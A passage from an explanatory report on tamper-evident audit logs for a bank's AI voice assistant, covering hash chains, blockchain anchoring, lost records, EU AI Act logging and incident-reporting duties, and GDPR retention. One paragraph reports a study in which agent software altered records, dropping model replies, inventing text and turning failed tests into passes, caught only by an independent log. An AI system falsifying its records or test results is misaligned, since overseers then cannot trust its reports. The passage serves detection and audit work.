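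After a crash, the system discards an incomplete final record but does not start if a complete record is damaged. It also checks that the sequence numbers run from zero without a gap. Checking and sorting 100,000 records took just under a second. If a write fails during normal service, the system stops instead of skipping a number. The bank then has to decide whether the assistant should keep running without new records (fail open) or stop too (fail closed), the same choice it faces when a guardrail crashes.

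A separate process groups the records into Merkle trees and signs each root with a link to the previous group. Building and signing a group of 100,000 records took 97 milliseconds. Without an outside witness, the key holder could still sign two conflicting histories or restore an older copy of the whole log.

The records store prompts only as hashes, but Beshane warns that hashing does not hide values that are easy to guess. Someone who knows the first six and last four digits of a card has only a million possible numbers to try. The bank should therefore not treat a hashed card number as anonymous.

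### Publishing checkpoints outside the bank

Agent Flight Recorder addresses the problem of conflicting histories, which RuntimeGuard-AI V2 does not solve. It groups events into Merkle trees, combines each new root with the previous one, and anchors the 32-byte result by publishing it on a public blockchain. Anchoring exposed all ten alternative histories that the unanchored chain had failed to detect, because their roots did not match the published ones.

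Anchoring less often costs less but leaves more recent records open to rewriting. Bindschaedler and colleagues used a test network to measure the computation each anchor needs, then estimated the price from assumed fees. Anchoring 100,000 events in groups of 100 would cost an estimated $6,885 on Ethereum itself and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At those prices, the bank could anchor its million daily records in groups of 1,000 on the cheaper network for about $2.30 a day, which would leave roughly the last minute and a half of records unprotected.

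The bank may not need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that storage that prevents records from being rewritten is enough for internal audits, and that an independent log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler where both sides already agree on an auditor. A blockchain is more useful when two organisations in a dispute have no intermediary they both trust. The study did not test the alternatives, so this advice is based only on analysis.

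The full system's median time per event was about 0.05 milliseconds, but this is not comparable with RuntimeGuard-AI's 16 milliseconds. The study doesn't report whether the system waited for storage to confirm each record, and a median this short suggests that it didn't. The blockchain holds only hashes, so if the bank lost the records themselves, the anchors would show that a log had existed but not what was in it.

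### Records lost under load

A log can also lose records without any crash or tampering. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) measured what happened when several processes wrote to the same log file at once.

| Processes writing at once | Records lost before the fix |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

Twelve lines were also damaged, and the software that read the log skipped malformed lines without a warning. Jing then made each process lock the file, write its record in one operation and wait for storage to confirm it. No records were lost in five repetitions at each level, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. RuntimeGuard-AI V2 also lets only one writer add records at a time.

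Nitro uses a different design to log faster. In stress tests of operating-system logs, it lost almost no records, while the other systems lost between 31 and 98 per cent. Those tests generate far more events than a bank's assistant would, but the bank should still test its log at peak traffic. A hash chain won't reveal a record lost before the chain includes it, because the next record links to the last surviving one and the chain remains valid. The bank can find such gaps by numbering requests before they reach the logger, or by comparing the day's request count with its record count.

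A large log can also be slow to search. Jing's system took 164 milliseconds to find a recent record in a log of 50,000 lines, which the bank would produce in just over an hour. Reading from the end of the file cut this to 0.83 milliseconds, but finding the oldest record still took 228 milliseconds. The bank would need an index to find call 5521 quickly among millions of records.

### What a valid log can leave out or get wrong

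*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that signatures, hash chains and checkpoints of an operator's own records cannot show that those records are complete. Suppose a voice service's log contains two calls. The log, its signatures and its checkpoints would be identical whether those were the only calls or a third took place and was never logged, so no check of them can distinguish the two cases.

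One authentic record of call 5521 is therefore enough to disprove the claim that the assistant never repeated a card number in June. To support the claim, the bank would also need evidence that it had logged every call. The phone company's list of connected calls could help, because the voice service does not write it.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested tamper detection with AI coding agents. The researchers made the software that runs an agent omit the model's reply from 14 records and add an invented sentence to another 14. The software's own hash chain verified all 28 altered records. Comparing them with a second log, kept outside that software, exposed every alteration. In a later test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. It also revealed that one widely used agent program had accidentally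 left out some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs.

A second log does not help if both logs receive the same false information. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues changed failed software tests to passes before the results reached the model or the agent's record, so the log of messages to the model also contained the false results. A separate log of the test program's exit codes exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed. A wrong transcript could likewise appear in both the bank's log and the model provider's, and only the original recording would reveal the error.

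RuntimeGuard-AI V2 does not verify the model name, user or time that other software gives it, so its signed records would not show whether the provider had replaced the model but kept its name. To establish which model produced a reply, the bank would need either trusted hardware that reports which software it ran or a mathematical proof of the computation, and RuntimeGuard-AI V2 provides neither.

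## What laws and standards require to be logged, kept and reported

The EU's AI Act requires logs, monitoring and incident reports for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, which probably do not include the bank's assistant. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended text, shows that the Act also applies to companies outside the EU when the output of their systems is used inside it. The bank, which is British, would therefore have to follow the Act for customers in Dublin but not for those in Leeds.

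### Why the assistant is probably not high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can be high-risk. It can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment (Annex I of the Act), or it can have a sensitive use listed in Annex III. For a bank, the closest entry in Annex III is evaluating a person's creditworthiness, which isn't part of explaining a pension or replacing a lost card. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), a set of Commission slides, gives customer-service chatbots as an example of AI that is not high-risk.

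This could change if the assistant started asking customers about their income and debts and telling them whether they qualify for a mortgage. William Fry, a law firm, reads the draft guidelines as making any system that evaluates creditworthiness high-risk, whatever else it does, so building the feature into a support chatbot would not avoid that classification. A system that only sets prices would not fall into this category. According to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), the draft treats bank accounts and mortgages as essential services, but not share trading or premium credit cards, so a creditworthiness check for a premium card might also fall outside the category.

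The phone line could also bring the assistant under Annex III, which covers emotion recognition. A detector that infers fear from a caller's voice could therefore be high-risk, but one that detects a second voice in the room would not be inferring an emotion.

If the bank turned a general chatbot into a mortgage checker, it would become the provider of a high-risk system, with heavier duties than a deployer. The chatbot's original provider would have to supply documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, unless that provider had clearly ruled out high-risk use. DLA Piper (2026) warns that providers who advertise their models for such uses may be unable to avoid the classification by excluding those uses in their terms of service.

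### What a mortgage checker would have to log

| Article | Who it binds | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it records events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system as its instructions direct, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities |
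| 72 | Provider | Monitor the system after release, following a written plan |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities |

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a log must record events that help to identify risks or substantial modifications, and events that the provider and deployer need for monitoring. The Act lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those systems must record when each use started and ended, the database they searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the match. The provider of a mortgage checker has to decide which fields to log. The bank's change of prompt and speech recogniser on 3 June would probably belong in the log because it might be a substantial modification.

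Other laws can set a different period from the six-month minimum, and banks must keep the logs with the records that financial-services law requires, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Six months would be too short for many mortgage complaints. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. The bank could check this by asking staff to find the records of a few randomly chosen old calls.

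Suppliers will control some logs. The provider of a high-risk system must therefore have a written agreement with suppliers of components, such as the speech recogniser, that specifies the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

### Which dates apply

As of December 2026, none of the duties in the table has practical effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Articles 12, 19 and 26. They now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to the uses in Annex III, which would include the mortgage checker. They apply to regulated products from 2 August 2028.

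Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone, so artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of incident reporting. But according to the Commission's slides, no system counts as high-risk until Article 6, which defines the category, applies. Until then, duties for high-risk systems elsewhere in the Act apply to no one. The slides concerned the original proposal, but the final law also postponed the definition, so the reasoning should still hold.

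Older systems may avoid the duties for longer. If the bank launched its mortgage checker in November 2027, the high-risk rules would apply only after a significant change to its design. The Omnibus doesn't specify how large that change must be. Replacing the underlying model might count, and the bank's dated deployment records would show when the bank made the switch.

Two AI Act rules already cover ordinary assistants, but neither requires a log. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Providers of systems that generate speech must also mark it as artificial, and those with systems on the market before August had until 2 December to do so.

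### Reporting a serious incident

OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* summarises the definition of a serious incident as one involving death or serious harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. The Act does not require reports of lesser incidents, according to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025). The final guidance had not appeared when the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed progress in summer 2026.

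The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives the deadlines. A provider must report as soon as it establishes that a causal link with its system is at least reasonably likely, and no later than:

- 2 days after becoming aware of a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure
- 10 days after becoming aware of a death
- 15 days after becoming aware of any other serious incident

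Suppose that on 1 March 2028 the bank discovers that its mortgage checker has been rejecting callers with a particular accent because the recogniser mishears their incomes. If this amounts to unlawful discrimination, the bank has until 16 March to report it, and can send an incomplete report first. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. It could still replay the calls on a copy of the system, but not replace the recogniser in the only existing version.

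If the bank were only the deployer, it would have to tell the provider immediately, and then the authorities. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that the provider's reporting duties pass to the deployer if the provider can't be reached, for example because it doesn't answer within 24 hours. The bank therefore needs an emergency contact at each provider.

Call 5521, in which the assistant repeated a card number, would not fall under Article 73 because the assistant is not high-risk, but data-protection law could still apply. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), of which Britain has kept its own version, gives organisations 72 hours to report a personal-data breach to the regulator unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Reading the card number back to its owner is probably not such a breach, but reading it to an impostor could be.

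### What the Act leaves open

None of these articles prescribes a drift test or an alarm threshold, so a provider could meet the monitoring duty with statistical tests on guardrail scores, weekly human review or another method that fits its monitoring plan. The Act also doesn't specify how small a change monitoring must be able to detect, so it doesn't rule out a monthly test with too few answers to notice that refusals have risen by half. None of the articles prescribes a hash chain, and Article 12 doesn't require that later edits to a log be detectable.

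The Omnibus replaced the planned compulsory template for monitoring with a voluntary one, which the Commission must publish with guidance by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin for Annex III systems. A deployer's monitoring duty depends largely on the provider's instructions, so if these require fixed probes every week, the bank should run them. However, the Act treats a bank as meeting the monitoring duty if it follows the internal-governance rules in financial-services law.

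Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned systems that can foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The Omnibus lists prompt guardrails and content filters among the possible safeguards. Under the Omnibus, providers are also expected to correct misuse that they observe or that others report. It sets no minimum recall, so a provider would have to use its own test results to argue that its guardrail is adequate.

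### Published standards and drafts

Technical standards may eventually fill in some of these details.

| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages the AI it provides or uses | Published in 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging events in AI systems | Final draft in June 2026 |
| EN 18229-1 | Logging under the AI Act | Draft open for comment in mid-2026 |

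EN 18229-1 is a draft for public comment, as the letters DC in its BSI catalogue number indicate, although BSI's *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists it as "Current" and "Published". According to VDE, the draft distinguishes changes inside a system, such as its performance or data, from changes in its users or surroundings. This is close to the difference between behaviour drift and traffic drift.

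iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026) shows that Slovenia published the European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 in May. A certificate for this standard is evidence that a bank has a process for managing AI, but not that its log recorded a particular call. It is also not the standard being written for the AI Act's own quality-management rules, which the Commission requested separately. Even the standards written for the Act will be voluntary, and a provider can show in other ways that it complies.

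### State laws in the US

California and New York have incident-reporting laws for large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours. A bank that only uses someone else's model is not a frontier developer, even if its revenue is above that threshold, but the laws could bind the company that supplies the model.

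### Keeping evidence without keeping too much personal data

The GDPR requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. The Omnibus confirms that data-protection law still applies to data processed under the AI Act. Article 12 of the AI Act requires a record of events, not a copy of every conversation, which limits its conflict with the GDPR. The GDPR's limits are harder to reconcile with the needs of an investigator, who may have to replay the original call.

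This conflict is sharper for voices, faces and identity documents because customers cannot easily replace them if they leak. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* describe voice data as inherently biometric, and stricter conditions apply when a company uses it to identify someone. A photograph of a face becomes biometric data under the GDPR only when software processes it in a way that can identify the person. A photograph of a passport also reveals the holder's name, date of birth and document number, even if no software processes the face.

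The bank has four main ways to limit what it keeps from a call.

| What the bank keeps | What an investigator can do later | What the investigator cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Full recording, with restricted access | Replay the call and compare it with the transcript | Nothing is lost, but a leak would expose the whole call |
| Redacted recording | Hear the conversation and see where a number was removed | Reproduce a failure that depended on the removed digits |
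| Full recording, deleted after 90 days | Replay the call for 90 days | Replay it when a complaint arrives in month eight |
| Hash only | Check whether a file from someone else is identical to the original | Hear or replay the call |

Redaction can fail for the same reason as the guardrail. Software that detects only numerals would miss card numbers written as words, and the bank would then store the numbers its guardrail had failed to block. The bank should test redaction on known guardrail failures.

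A hash could not verify a recording the customer made of call 5521 on her own phone, because her file would differ from the bank's. Data-protection law can also still apply to a hashed card number, because the EU's data-protection authorities classed hashing as pseudonymisation, not anonymisation, in *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques*.

The bank would probably do best to combine these methods. It could keep versions, scores and decisions for as long as financial rules require, and keep full recordings for 90 days, accessible only to a few named investigators. After a complaint or drift alarm, it would suspend deletion of the affected calls. For call 5521, the suspension should cover every call V-13 answered, so that the bank can trace other affected customers. The GDPR allows an organisation to refuse an erasure request if it needs the data for a legal claim, but the bank should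 still delete unaffected calls on schedule.

Recordings should stay outside the hash-chained log, so the bank can delete one without breaking the chain. The log should record each deletion and the rule behind it, or an investigator might mistake a routine deletion for tampering.

Permanent test sets need similar care. Adding the original recording of call 5521 to voice test T-31 would keep the customer's voice and card number indefinitely. The bank could instead ask an actor to repeat the call with a dummy card number, then check whether V-13 still fails on the new recording. If it does, the bank can add that recording to the test and delete the original once the complaint is closed.
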